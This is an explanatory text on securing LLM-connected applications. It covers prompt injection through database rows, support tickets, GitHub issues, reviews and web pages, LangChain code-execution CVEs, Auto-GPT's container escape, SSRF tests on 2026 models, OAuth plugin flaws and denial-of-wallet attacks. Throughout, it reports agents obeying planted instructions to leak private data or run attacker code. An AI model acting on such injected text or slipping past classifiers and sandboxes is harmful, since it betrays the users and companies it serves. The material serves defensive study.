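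### Why a rule in the prompt is not access control

The rule that allows only `SELECT` is part of the model's context, and other text there, including the attacker's, can override it. The rule can look effective in testing because the model refuses obvious requests. Pedro and colleagues know of no way to write a prompt that is provably secure against every input.

Each database account has a list of permissions, and the database checks every command against that list. If the chatbot's account may only run `SELECT`, a command to delete a table returns an error, even if an attacker completely controls the model.

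Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) takes the same view in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, which recommends safeguards that don't depend on a model and that limit what the system can do. It advises designers to assume that an attacker who controls the model has direct access to its tools. The agency published the guidance on 8 December 2025 because the shared term "injection" was misleading people, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*. Developers who expect a complete fix like the one for SQL injection may leave their systems exposed.

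### What read-only access still gives away

A read-only account stops four of the seven attacks, the ones that change data. It doesn't stop the other three, because two of them only read data and the third, the false answer, needs only the query required to answer the user's question.

*Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a chatbot usually connects to a database through one account shared by all its users. That account must read whatever any of them may need, so it can read more than any single user should. The paper examines six systems that analyse data with a language model, including the commercial services Databricks Genie and BigQuery, and finds substantial vulnerabilities. In most of its attacks, an outsider plants data and an innocent employee later triggers the attack by asking an ordinary question.

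Queries that are harmless individually can reveal a secret when combined. Suppose a company lets its chatbot report average salaries but never an individual's. A department of ten people earns €50,000 on average, or €500,000 in total. The nine who joined before this year earn €48,000 on average, or €432,000 in total, so the one newcomer earns €68,000. A permission system that checks each query separately would allow both. An agent can work through many such combinations on its own. Wang and colleagues note that ordinary access controls may miss the cumulative leak.

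Queries that only read data can also take a lot of computing time. Many queries join two tables by matching records that share a value. If 10,000 records in each table have the same value, the join produces 100 million pairs. Wang and colleagues describe an attacker who plants a few such values to make a valid query far slower, which also slows the database for other users. The model can't easily predict this because it lacks information about the tables' sizes and how their values are distributed.

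Planted data can mislead an analysis without any extra query. In one example, under a column's description, revenue figures should be used as they are, but a planted file contains an instruction to multiply them by 1.5. With no rule about which source takes precedence, the system follows the file and reports inflated revenue.

### Four defences

In the first version of their paper, Pedro and colleagues tested four defences on a bookshop application with about 212,000 books and two million reviews. All seven attacks worked on this application too, with the planted text in a product review. No single defence stopped all seven, but the four together did.

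| Defence | Stops | Misses | Time added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only database account | All attacks that change data | Both attacks that read private data, the false answer | Negligible |
| Query rewriting | Both attacks that read private data | All attacks that change data, the false answer | 1.87 milliseconds |
| Checking model | Both attacks with planted text | All attacks typed into the chat | About 0.4 seconds |
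| Preloaded data | Both attacks that read private data | All attacks that change data, the false answer | 0.7 milliseconds, plus longer prompts |

**Database permissions.** The application keeps two connections to the database. One has full permissions and serves the rest of the site, while the chatbot's connection can only read. This is the strongest of the four defences and adds almost no overhead, but it rules out chatbots that are meant to change records. PostgreSQL's row-level security can also restrict access to individual rows, although Pedro and colleagues say that permissions apply only to whole tables. To use it, the database needs the identity of the user each query is for.

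The published version replaces this defence with a program that reads each query and allows only `SELECT` queries. The researchers wanted defences that developers could add to LangChain without changing the database. The check stopped the same attacks and took 0.7 milliseconds. But it has to recognise every kind of command that can change data, and *Words Become SQL* mentions known cases in which prompt injection bypassed the restrictions of tools that were supposed to be read-only, so using both defences is safer.

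**Query rewriting.** A program changes each query so that it can only reach the current user's records. If member 5 of a site gets the model to ask for everyone's phone number, the program turns

`SELECT phone FROM members`

into

`SELECT phone FROM (SELECT * FROM members WHERE member_id = 5) AS own_record`

The inner query runs first and leaves only member 5's own record, so the outer one returns a single phone number. The 5 has to come from the login, not the conversation, or a user could again claim to be somebody else. The developer also has to list every sensitive table and the condition that applies to it, and a forgotten table gets no protection. The method doesn't suit the office assistant well, since its users are employees who may look at any customer's records.

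A second model, the **checking model**, reads the query results before the first model does and stops the process if it finds signs of an attack. It has no access to the database. The published version tested three designs on 60 planted texts written by the hired analysts and compared them with Rebuff, a general detector of prompt injection.

| What the checking model works with | Detected, GPT-3.5 | Detected, GPT-4 |
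|---|---|---|
| The query results | 55% | 98% |
| The results and the user's question | 88% | 95% |
| The same, and it writes down its reasoning first | 100% | 93% |
| Rebuff | 78% | 80% |

GPT-3.5 did far better once it had the question, which helps it tell which text belongs in the results. GPT-4's decline was about three texts out of 60 and may be chance. With a small specialised model running first to save time, the last GPT-3.5 design caught all but five of 1,120 attacks (99.55%). It raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results, though the true rate could be as high as about 2%.

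Many of the 1,120 attacks were machine-written variations on the analysts' texts, and none was written to get past this particular checker. EchoLeak's email was designed to get past Microsoft's classifier, and it succeeded. Pedro and colleagues think the method can reduce the number of successful attacks but not prevent them all, because the checking model is itself open to prompt injection.

**Preloaded data.** The application puts the user's own records in the prompt before the conversation, so the model rarely needs to query the database. This works for an account page with a few orders but not for two million reviews, because long prompts cost more and each model has a maximum prompt length. In the published version, the model can still send a query if the preloaded data seems insufficient, and an attacker might persuade it to do so. The protection is therefore reliable only if the application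 removes the query tool.

### The Supabase demonstration

By 2025, developers could connect an agent to a database through MCP in minutes. Supabase, which hosts PostgreSQL databases, published an MCP server for its service. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, July 2025) describes an attack on this server that the security company General Analysis had demonstrated.

In the scenario, a developer uses Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and asks it to list the latest support tickets. One ticket, from the attacker, contains instructions to read a private table called `integration_tokens` and add the contents to the ticket as a new message. The agent reads the ticket, queries the private table and writes the result into the table of support messages, where the attacker can see it.

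This attack works like the seventh attack from 2023, but it changes the database to get data out, whereas the earlier attacker wanted to change a record. In both, the attacker plants text through a public form, another person's ordinary question retrieves it, and the agent runs additional queries. The database had row-level security, but the agent connected through an account called `service_role`, which is exempt from it. Willison notes that this one server met all three of his conditions for data theft: access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send data out.

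Supabase replied two months later in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), which said that no customer had reported a leak through MCP. It also insisted that MCP does not bypass row-level security, but conceded that the server had run with higher privileges in this case. Both statements can be true, but the distinction does little to help a developer whose agent uses an account exempt from row-level security.

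Supabase had already tried to protect agents by wrapping query results in a warning not to follow any commands inside them. It tested the warning on weaker models, which are easier to manipulate, and experimented with classifiers. It reported that these measures reduced the risk without removing it.

Read-only mode would have blocked this attack, because the agent could not have written the data into the ticket. Supabase now recommends this mode by default. The server runs queries through a read-only PostgreSQL account and disables its other tools that make changes. But the agent could still read the private table, and the data could leave through another tool or a link. Supabase therefore considers prompt injection the main concern even in read-only mode, and its firmest advice is never to connect an agent to live customer data. It suggests using a test or anonymised copy, but acknowledges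 that many people who build software with AI work directly on their live database.

Supabase recommends that developers who do connect an agent approve every tool call by hand. It warns that people tire of this and that part of a call may be hidden off screen. A developer who has approved many harmless queries may stop reading them.

### The same attacks on models of 2026

The simplest of these texts don't work on newer models. In April 2026, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested techniques similar to those of Pedro and colleagues on seven recent models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and several open models. None of the techniques succeeded. Plain commands to ignore earlier instructions, for example, no longer reliably worked.

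This is real progress, but it is little evidence of how models would handle a determined attacker. The two researchers did not try to improve the wording of their attack, and their full experiment tested web requests, leaving a similar one on SQL for later. In that experiment, a planted review led Llama 3.3 to break an explicit rule in its prompt in all ten trials, while the other six models always obeyed the rule. A developer who switches to a cheaper model could lose this protection even if the application's code stays the same.

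They recommend keeping the database's defences whichever model is used: a read-only account, a list of permitted tables and columns, and a program that parses each query and rejects destructive ones. Pedro and colleagues go further, advising developers to avoid model-written SQL where they can and give the model fixed functions like `find_invoices` instead. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* objects that developers would then have to predict all the data that future tasks will need. This limitation matters much more for an analyst exploring sales figures than for an assistant that answers the same few questions every day.

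A fixed function can still leak data if it doesn't check who is asking. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recount a reported case in which a public chatbot looked up orders by number. The chatbot never wrote its own queries, but the function it called did not check whether the order belonged to the person in the chat. The order numbers followed a predictable six-digit pattern, so an outsider could guess them and collect other customers' email and delivery addresses.

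`find_invoices` has the same gap. The office assistant's runtime could close it by looking up the sender's address in the customer database and allowing only that customer's number while the assistant writes the reply.

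## Running code and web requests that a model wrote

A database query is a small program in a language made for working with tables. Many early systems let the model write Python, a general-purpose language whose programs can also open files, contact other computers and start other software. An attacker who can influence such a program may gain control of the machine that runs it.

### Why developers let models write programs

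MRKL's calculator took two numbers and one operation. NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* gives an example of a question that doesn't fit that form: "What is the sum of the first six Fibonacci numbers?" But a model can write a few lines of Python that generate the numbers and add them. The model only has to get the method right, because the Python interpreter, which runs the code, does the arithmetic.

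Code can also combine many tool calls. Suppose an employee asks the office assistant which of 200 customers have more than one unpaid invoice. A model that makes one call at a time has to call `find_invoices` 200 times and read 200 results. A short program can make the same calls in a loop and return only the final list.

### The flaw in its simplest form

The core of a runtime that executes such programs can be two lines long:

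`code = model(question)`
`exec(code)`

The Python function `exec` runs any text it receives as a program, with the same permissions as the runtime. If the runtime can read a password file or delete a folder, code the model wrote can too. A schema check doesn't help, because it accepts any valid program as an argument.

*Generative AI Models* (2024) illustrates the danger with a web application that solves math problems. An attacker words a "problem" so that the model writes code that encrypts a connected database or returns its contents. This is remote code execution, in which an outsider runs code of their choice on someone else's machine.

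### LangChain's maths chains

LLMMathChain, LangChain's component for mathematical questions, ran code that the model wrote. Its template contained instructions to solve maths problems, but NVIDIA's security team told the model to repeat some code exactly, and the chain ran it.

Someone had already reported the flaw publicly on January 30, 2023, and two more reports followed in February. LangChain did not fix it right away, so NVIDIA requested a CVE number, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) appeared on April 5. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

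Later versions of the chain require numexpr, a library that evaluates numerical expressions, as LangChain's source code shows. Evaluating a formula is much safer than running a program if the library accepts only formulas. But numexpr's evaluation function could run arbitrary code, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2023-162* (2023).

A second component, PALChain, had the model write a Python program for each problem and also ran it with `exec`. GitLab's *CVE-2023-36258* (2023) gives this flaw the same severity score. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Multiple Vulnerabilities Affecting LangChain Gen AI* (2024) reports that researchers at Palo Alto Networks found a way around the first fix, and Safety's *langchain-experimental* lists a way around the next one. Python offers many ways to call the same function, so a filter that blocks dangerous commands by name has to anticipate all of them.

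| Flaw | Component | What ran the model's text | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-29374 | LLMMathChain | `exec` | LangChain 0.0.141, according to NVIDIA |
| CVE-2023-39631 | Calculations with numexpr | numexpr's evaluation function | LangChain 0.0.308 |
| CVE-2023-36258 | PALChain | `exec` | LangChain 0.0.247 |
| CVE-2024-27444, the second bypass | PALChain | Built-in Python features that got past the earlier fixes | Experimental package 0.0.52 |
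| CVE-2024-46946 | LLMSymbolicMathChain | `eval`, a relative of `exec`, inside an algebra library | Experimental package 0.3.1 |

In two of the five cases, the interpreter was inside a mathematics library, so a developer who searched only LangChain's own code for `exec` would have missed it.

In *Goodbye CVEs, Hello langchain_experimental*, LangChain (2023) announced that it had moved every component with a CVE into a separate package. The move protected developers who didn't need those components, but it didn't make the components safe. The package's December 2025 release still carries a warning that parts of it may be dangerous outside a sandbox, a restricted environment for running code.

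### From a web page to the host computer

In the LangChain cases, the attacker types the request. Positive Security's *Hacking Auto-GPT and escaping its docker container* (2023) showed that an attacker could instead target Auto-GPT through a web page containing instructions in text too small for a person to see. Auto-GPT reads them when the user asks for something harmless, such as a summary of the website.

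Auto-GPT's browsing tool gave the main model a summary of each page, which usually lost the exact wording of the researchers' planted instructions. The tool also added the page's first five links word for word, so the researchers put their instructions in a link. They also found a way to make the summarising model repeat a passage exactly. After about a day of work, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. GPT-4 sometimes refused to use `eval` on downloaded code and wrote a safer version, but it never did so for another method with the same effect. The researchers concluded that it had learned to avoid `eval` without understanding the danger.

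By default, Auto-GPT asked the user to approve each command. Users could approve several commands in advance, trusting the plan on the screen, or turn approval off. Researchers found that a web page could change the colours of Auto-GPT's messages, which might have let an attacker fake a system message asking for approval.

Once approved, the code ran inside a Docker container, which has its own files and normally can't change the computer that hosts it. However, in one common way of installing Auto-GPT, the container could write to the file that defined its settings. The malicious code rewrote that file and stopped Auto-GPT. When the user restarted it, the new settings gave the attacker's code control of the host computer. NVD's *CVE-2023-37273* identifies the file's lack of write protection as the cause.

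Auto-GPT 0.4.3 fixed the container escape and the fake messages, but web pages could still cause code to run inside the container. Positive Security listed that flaw as affecting all versions.

### How common the flaw was

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, searched 11 Python frameworks for the same flaw. Their program starts from functions that execute code, such as `exec`, and traces the chain of callers back to functions that application developers use directly. In LangChain, for example, one path leads back from `exec` to the function that creates an agent for analysing tables. The researchers checked each path by hand, because a path doesn't prove that an attacker controls the text that gets executed.

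The program found 51 paths in under a minute, and 44 of them could lead to arbitrary code execution. The researchers counted 20 separate flaws: 19 let an attacker run code, and one let an attacker read and write files. Auto-GPT was the only framework with no flaws, because the version they tested ran model-written code in a separate container. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) gives lower figures, 13 flaws in six frameworks, because it cites the first version of the study.

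Liu and colleagues then tested 51 web applications that seemed likely to use the vulnerable functions. A model can produce a plausible result without running code, so they checked that each application really ran code by asking for calculations that the models of the time couldn't do by prediction, such as the cryptographic hash of a random string. Twenty applications passed this test, and 16 of them could be made to run the researchers' commands.

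| Outcome | Applications |
|---|---|
| Attacker could run code | 16 |
| Attacker could manipulate database queries | 1 |
| Application broken or unusable | 13 |
| Application could not run code | 10 |
| Application restricted what users could ask | 3 |
| Code ran safely in the user's own browser | 2 |
| Other or unknown reasons | 6 |

The attacks therefore worked on a third of the applications. The researchers picked applications that were likely to be vulnerable, so this share can't be generalised to all applications built on language models. But most of the attacks that failed did so because the application was broken or didn't run code, not because it had good defences. Seven of the 16 successful attacks needed no special techniques. In another seven, the researchers had to persuade the model to ignore its instructions, and in two they had to get around restrictions on the code.

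In 14 cases, the attacker could gain lasting control of the server, and in four of these also administrator rights. That endangers everyone who uses the application. On their own copy of one application, the researchers changed the program to secretly record the API keys that visitors typed in, while everything else worked as usual.

### Making a server fetch a private page

A model can also do harm through web requests, without writing any code. Many servers have an administration page that requires no password because only programs on the same machine can reach it. In *server-side request forgery* (SSRF), an outsider makes the server fetch such a page for them. The server returns the page because the request comes from a trusted machine.

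Models that call APIs are vulnerable to this attack because they often choose the address a request goes to. One LangChain component gave the model a web service's documentation and let it write the address of each request. NVIDIA's team put a different address in their question, and the component fetched that page instead. GitLab's *CVE-2023-32786* (2023) warns that the fetched page can also inject text into later steps. GitLab lists version 0.0.156 as fixed, but NVIDIA reported that 0.0.193 still appeared vulnerable, so developers who relied on the advisory may have stayed exposed.

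The office assistant would have this weakness if it could open links in customers' emails. An attacker could send a link to an internal page, and the assistant might include the page's contents in its reply.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested server-side request forgery (SSRF) in April 2026 on a deliberately vulnerable concert-ticket assistant. Its only tool fetched any address the model supplied. An administration service on the same machine held user records and could delete users and events. The table shows how many of ten direct requests succeeded against each model when the prompt had no rule about addresses.

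| Model | Find out whether an internal service is running | Read user records | Make a change and report it | Make a change that returns no data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

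When the service returned a confirmation, GPT-oss and Gemini made the change every time, although they revealed records less often. How often a model refuses therefore doesn't necessarily match how serious the action is. In the first three columns, an attack counted as a success only if the model also repeated the result to the attacker, so the server may have carried out some requests that were counted as failures. The ten trials also took place in one conversation, where an early refusal could make later ones more likely. Claude's refusals shrank from long explanations to almost single words.

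Adding a list of permitted addresses to the prompt stopped all four direct attacks on every model, but it was less reliable against instructions planted in a concert review. With the list, successful attacks using the review fell from five out of ten to none on GPT-oss but rose from six to ten on Llama. The rise doesn't prove that the list made Llama more vulnerable, because the review used to test the list contained extra text that posed as an update to the list.

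The dependable fix is to have the model supply only the name of an event and have ordinary software build the address. If the model must choose addresses, the software should reject internal ones, including those reached through a redirect from a permitted page. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also recommend blocking requests to internal addresses at the network level and requiring a login for administration pages.

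### Other programs that run what the model writes

Python interpreters aren't the only programs that treat a model's text as instructions. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe several others, although they measured only SSRF.

| Program that receives the text | Possible result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Web browser that displays the answer | A script runs in the page and reads the user's login token | Demonstrated on DeepSeek's chat service |
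| Template engine that fills in text on a server | Commands run on the server | Documented in a study of agent software |
| Parser for XML, a format for structured data | The server reveals a local file | Constructed example |
| MCP server that runs cloud commands | An extra command runs on the developer's machine | CVE-2025-5277 |

The last case involves aws-mcp-server, which lets a model manage Amazon's cloud services by writing commands. The server also ran a second command if one followed the first on the same line. In the attack, a developer unknowingly adds a file with hidden instructions from a code repository to a coding assistant's context. When the developer asks for a list of stored data, the model adds the attacker's command after the usual one.

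Positive Security had found the same weakness in 2023 in Auto-GPT's optional list of permitted commands. A forbidden command could get through if it followed a permitted one. Safer software passes the program's name and its arguments separately, so no part of the text can start another command.

### What a sandbox restricts

Filters on the code keep failing, so it is safer to assume that some of it will be hostile and run it in a sandbox, which limits what it can do. *From Prompts to Pwns* (Lynch and Harang, 2025) and the NCSC apply the same reasoning to an agent's tools.

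| Resource | Useful limit | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Files | A temporary folder and nothing else | The code rewrites its own container's settings, as in Auto-GPT |
| Network | No connections, or only to listed addresses | The code sends data out, downloads more code or reaches internal pages |
| Time and memory | A fixed maximum for each run | An endless loop slows the server for everyone |
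| Secrets | No passwords or API keys inside | The code reads keys that the application stores on the server |

Restrictions on the model's code have to come from outside the program. PandasAI, a framework for analysing tables, limited which Python commands the code could use, but Liu and colleagues got around these limits using Python's own features. The operating system can enforce limits more reliably, for example by refusing a process's requests to open files or start programs. Applications can also run the code in the user's browser, as two of those tested did, so that hostile code never reaches the server. But fewer Python libraries work there, and the first visit can be slow because the browser may have to download a Python interpreter.

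The risk also depends on what else is in the sandbox. When users ran Auto-GPT directly on their computer, it ran the model's code in a clean container that couldn't read the OpenAI API key. But when they ran all of Auto-GPT in a container, the model's code shared that container with Auto-GPT's own files. Positive Security noted the irony that this setup looked better isolated but was easier to damage.

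Even a sandbox that nobody can escape protects little if it contains a credential and has a network connection. Suppose the office assistant's programs run in one that contains the database password so that they can look up invoices. Without leaving the sandbox, a hostile program could copy every record the password gives access to and send them to an outside server.

The runtime could instead fetch the invoices itself and put them in the sandbox as a file. The program would then need neither the password nor the network. It could still misuse the invoices, but could leak them only through its output, which the runtime can check before the assistant uses it.

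## Credentials and borrowed authority

The runtime that fetches invoices for the sandbox still needs a credential to read them from the database. The database accepts that credential from anyone who presents it, so a company has to control both who can read its credentials and who can cause its software to use them.

### Where credentials are kept

A developer can put an API key in the model's instructions, but the model may repeat anything in its context. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang advise keeping secrets out of prompts and treating prompts as configuration that outsiders may recover. Many early systems instead used environment variables, which are settings the operating system passes to a program when it starts. In *ChatGPT Retrieval Plugin*, the instructions for a plugin that searched a company's documents, OpenAI had developers store the plugin's access token, an OpenAI API key and the database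 login this way.

| Where the credential is | Who can read it |
|---|---|
| In the prompt | The model's provider, anyone who can read the conversation logs, and anyone who gets the model to repeat its context |
| In an environment variable or settings file | The server's administrators and any program with the same permissions, including model-written code outside a sandbox |
| In a separate store that only the runtime can open | The runtime and its administrators |
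| On the server of a third-party tool | The tool's developer and anyone who breaks into that server |
| At the service that issued it | The service's administrators, unless the service keeps only a scrambled copy |

The runtime can attach the credential to each call, so the model never needs to receive it. *GoEx*, a 2024 design, gives the model a dummy key instead.

### API keys and OAuth

An API key is a long random string that a service issues to a customer. The customer's program sends the key with every request, and the service uses it to find and charge the customer's account. A key often works until someone deletes it. Like most access tokens, it is a *bearer* credential, which means anyone who holds it can use it.

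Keys suit a program that acts for one company. They suit an assistant with many users less well, because each user would have to hand over a key or a password. OAuth is a standard way for a user to give an application limited access without doing so. Suppose an employee wants a third-party office assistant to read her mailbox:

1. The assistant sends her browser to the mail service. The link names the assistant, the access it wants, the address to return to and a random value called the *state*.
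2. She logs in at the mail service, which shows her the requested access. The assistant never receives her password.
3. If she agrees, the mail service sends her browser back to the return address with a short-lived code and the same state value.
4. The assistant checks that the state matches the one it created, which shows that her browser started this sign-in.
5. The assistant's server exchanges the code for an access token in a direct request to the mail service.
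6. The server attaches the token to each later request, and the mail service checks that the token is valid and covers the action.

A credential's *scope* is the set of actions it permits. A token with the scope `files:read`, for example, can't change a file. The employee can cancel the token without changing her password. Tokens usually expire, and the assistant may receive a second, longer-lived token for renewing them.

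### The confused deputy

The wrong person can benefit from a credential even when it is perfectly protected. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) explains this with a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers used a shared compiler, a program that turns source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler wrote usage statistics to a file in a system directory, so the operating system let it write to any file in that directory. It also wrote debugging output to whatever file the customer named.

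One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The customer did not have permission to change that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and allowed the request, which destroyed the billing records.

Hardy considers several repairs. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output to the system directory, but some customers might have legitimate access to files there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but then someone would have to update the compiler for every new sensitive file. Tymshare's engineers let the compiler state, for each request, whether it was using its own authority or the customer's. That worked until other programs needed more than two kinds of authority.

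He prefers to solve this with a *capability*, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. A customer without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file, and so could not give the compiler one. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities and ordinary access control are fundamentally different.

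The office assistant is a deputy of this kind. An outsider can't query the customer database but can send an email that leads the assistant to query it. The database then checks the runtime's credential, which is valid. If the assistant looks up customer 4417 first at an employee's request and later on instructions in a hostile email, the database receives the same query with the same credential both times, with no indication of who prompted it.

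Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, note that ordinary authorisation checks whether a credential permits a call, but rarely whether the user's current request justifies it. A company may have good reasons to let an agent both read and export records, but a request for a summary doesn't justify an export. Checking each call against the request would require a policy system in front of the tools.

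Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends capabilities for agents, which would address part of the problem. The runtime could give the assistant access to one customer's invoices instead of the whole database. But the compiler's code kept its two purposes separate and lacked only a way to indicate to the operating system which one applied, whereas a language model can't reliably separate the employee's instructions from those in an email. If it holds capabilities for both the customer list and outgoing email, hostile text can still lead it to email the list out.

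### How ChatGPT plugins authenticated

With the plugins of 2023, hundreds of outside developers faced this problem, and each decided how their plugin would check incoming requests. OpenAI described four ways to do this.

| Option | How it worked | Could the plugin tell users apart? |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | Anyone could call the API | No |
| User-level token | Each user entered a token when adding the plugin | Only if the developer built a system of separate tokens |
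| Service-level token | The developer gave ChatGPT one token, which it used for every user | No |
| OAuth | Each user signed in and approved access | Yes |

A shared token identified a request as coming through ChatGPT but didn't identify the user, so the plugin couldn't limit users to their own records. OpenAI considered OAuth the most secure option, but the developer had to build the sign-in process.

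*Exploring ChatGPT App Ecosystem* (Yan, Ren and colleagues, 2024) examined all 1,038 plugins in ChatGPT's plugin store. Every plugin needed a manifest, a file describing it to ChatGPT, at a standard web address. The researchers could read 368 of these files, which gave the addresses of the plugins' APIs. They then sent requests to the APIs from outside ChatGPT, and 173 plugins returned valid data.

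The researchers class all 173 plugins as having broken access control, which overstates the problem because 141 of them declared no authentication, and a weather service, for example, may reasonably be open to anyone. The clearer failures are the 24 plugins that declared authentication but accepted requests without it, and the 8 that accepted a token published in their own manifests. OpenAI acknowledged the report but said fixing the problems was outside its scope. On April 9, 2024, the plugin store's last day, five of the eight still accepted the exposed token.

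### The flaws in plugin sign-in

OAuth protects users only if every party carries out its checks. In 2023, researchers at Salt Labs, part of Salt Security, found three places where a party failed to do so. Carmel (2024) explains each in *Security Flaws within ChatGPT Ecosystem Allowed Access to Accounts On Third-Party Websites*.

One flaw was in ChatGPT itself. When a user approved a new plugin, the plugin's website sent the browser back to ChatGPT with a code, and ChatGPT installed the plugin. ChatGPT used a state value, but it wasn't random, so an attacker could guess it. The attacker could therefore create a malicious plugin, obtain a code for it and send the finished link to someone else. The link led to OpenAI's real website, and clicking it installed the plugin in the victim's account without asking for confirmation. The attacker could then use the plugin to make ChatGPT forward almost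 everything the victim wrote. Protecting the victim's password doesn't prevent this attack, because the victim's software uses the attacker's credential.

Another flaw affected dozens of plugins built with a framework called PluginLab. PluginLab's server issued sign-in codes without checking who was requesting them. The request only had to include a member number, which anyone could calculate from the member's email address. One of these plugins, AskTheCode, answered questions about code on GitHub and stored its users' GitHub credentials. An attacker who knew a user's email address could get a sign-in code for that user's account and read their private source code through the plugin, without the user having to click on anything.

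Several plugins also failed to check the return address. With Charts by Kesem AI, an attacker could send a sign-in link containing their own address, and the plugin would deliver the victim's code there. Some plugins checked only the domain name, but all plugins returned to the same ChatGPT domain, so an attacker could use the address of a malicious plugin on that domain.

None of these attacks had to deceive the language model. The companies fixed the flaws before Salt Labs published them in March 2024, and Salt Security (2024) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited them. OpenAI replaced plugins with GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT that connect to outside services through actions. OpenAI's *GPT Action authentication* lets developers choose no authentication, an API key or OAuth, and requires a state value for OAuth. Carmel judged that GPTs solved most of the problems he had found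 in plugins, partly because they warn users when data goes to a third party.

### One token for public and private code

A correctly issued token can still grant too much access. GitHub's official MCP server lets an agent read code repositories, read the problem reports ("issues") people file about them, and propose changes. On May 26, 2025, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* showed how an outsider could use the server to obtain private data.

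In the demonstration, a user has one public and one private repository and works with them through Anthropic's Claude Desktop application. The attacker files an issue in the public repository, which anyone may do. In it, the attacker complains that the project's author deserves more recognition and asks for a new section about the author, based on all of the author's repositories. When the user's agent reads the open issues, it follows the request by collecting information from the private repository and putting it into a proposed change to the public one, where the attacker can read it.

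heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out that the attack used no bug in the server. The agent worked through the user's account, so it could reach whatever the user could. As with Hardy's compiler, each individual request was one that the credential permitted. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that users could avoid the attack by checking each action, but that the researchers suspected many choose "always allow".

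BeyondMachines' *GitHub AI integration allows attackers to access private repository data* (2025) recommends limiting the agent to the repositories it needs. This applies *least privilege*, the rule that a component gets only the permissions its task needs. With a token for the public repository alone, the agent might still have followed the instructions in the issue, but GitHub would have refused its request for private files. However, a developer who wants help with both repositories has to switch tokens or work in separate sessions.

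### What narrower tokens change for the office assistant

A company faces the same choice when it sets up the office assistant. It could give the assistant an administrator's token that covers every mailbox and the whole database, or three narrower tokens: one to read the shared mailbox, one to read the customer database and one to send email. Alternatively, the runtime could obtain new tokens for each task. In the running example, these would let the assistant read customer 4417's records and write to that customer's address.

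The table shows what an attacker gains by hijacking the assistant with an email, and by stealing a token outright.

| Attacker's goal | One full-access token | Three narrow tokens | Tokens for this task only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read customer records | All customers | All customers | Customer 4417 |
| Send them to an outside address | Yes | Yes | No |
| Change or delete customer records | Yes | No | No |
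| Read other employees' email | Yes | No | No |
| Use a stolen token later | For everything above, until someone cancels it | For one of the three functions, until it expires | For part of one task, probably for a few minutes |

Using three narrow tokens prevents a lot of damage, but an attacker who controls the assistant can still steal the customer list, because the assistant holds all three. Separate tokens protect much better against a thief who steals only one of them.

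Tokens limited to a single task prevent the theft, as long as the runtime rather than the model chooses the customer. The attacker could still make the assistant send customer 4417 a false reply. Many services don't offer tokens this narrow, because their scopes specify kinds of action, such as sending email, but not particular recipients. With those services, the company would have to enforce the limits in its own runtime.

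### Running up the owner's bill

An agent also has authority to spend money, since its owner pays for every token the model processes. Anyone who steals the owner's API key can use the model at the owner's expense. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies a *denial-of-wallet* attack that runs up the bill without stealing a key.

In their scenario, an attacker has gained control of the results returned by a tool that the agent already uses. A document search, for example, returns a plausible page padded with extra text and a suggestion to fetch the next page. The runtime adds this result to the context, and the owner pays for it again at every later step. If the initial prompt has *P* tokens and each result adds *T*, then *N* model calls process a total of

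*N* · *P* + *N*(*N* − 1)/2 · *T*

input tokens. Take a prompt of 2,000 tokens. A normal task with 5 calls and results of 500 tokens comes to 10,000 + 10 × 500 = 15,000 tokens. An attack that keeps the agent going for 40 calls with results of 1,000 tokens comes to 80,000 + 780 × 1,000 = 860,000. The number of calls is 8 times as high and the total input 57 times.

The researchers put list prices on 69 attack sessions and 9 normal ones, mostly with older models such as GPT-4o.

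| Sessions | Average cost | Highest cost | Sessions above $0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | $0.014 | $0.025 | 0 of 9 |
| Under attack | $0.82 | $3.40 | 51 of 69 |

At these averages, an agent that handles 1,000 requests a day would cost $820 instead of $14. But the normal sessions had a different task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the attack's effect. When Zhang and colleagues compared attacks and normal sessions with the same four steps, the most expensive attack raised the bill by only 25% to 31%. Most of the danger therefore seems to come from keeping the agent busy for longer.

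The user may not notice the padding. In a small test with a model labelled GPT-5.5, the tool added 400 tokens of padding to its results, and the agent still finished every task correctly. The excess input grew from 404 tokens to 812 and then 1,214 over three calls.

Deleting old results would save money but also remove information the agent needs. On tasks that depended on earlier results, agents with deleted history succeeded 2 times out of 12 with each of two providers. When short factual summaries replaced the full results instead, they succeeded 10 and 11 times. A spending limit that the runtime checks before each model call caps the loss, but an attacker can then stop the task by using up the budget.

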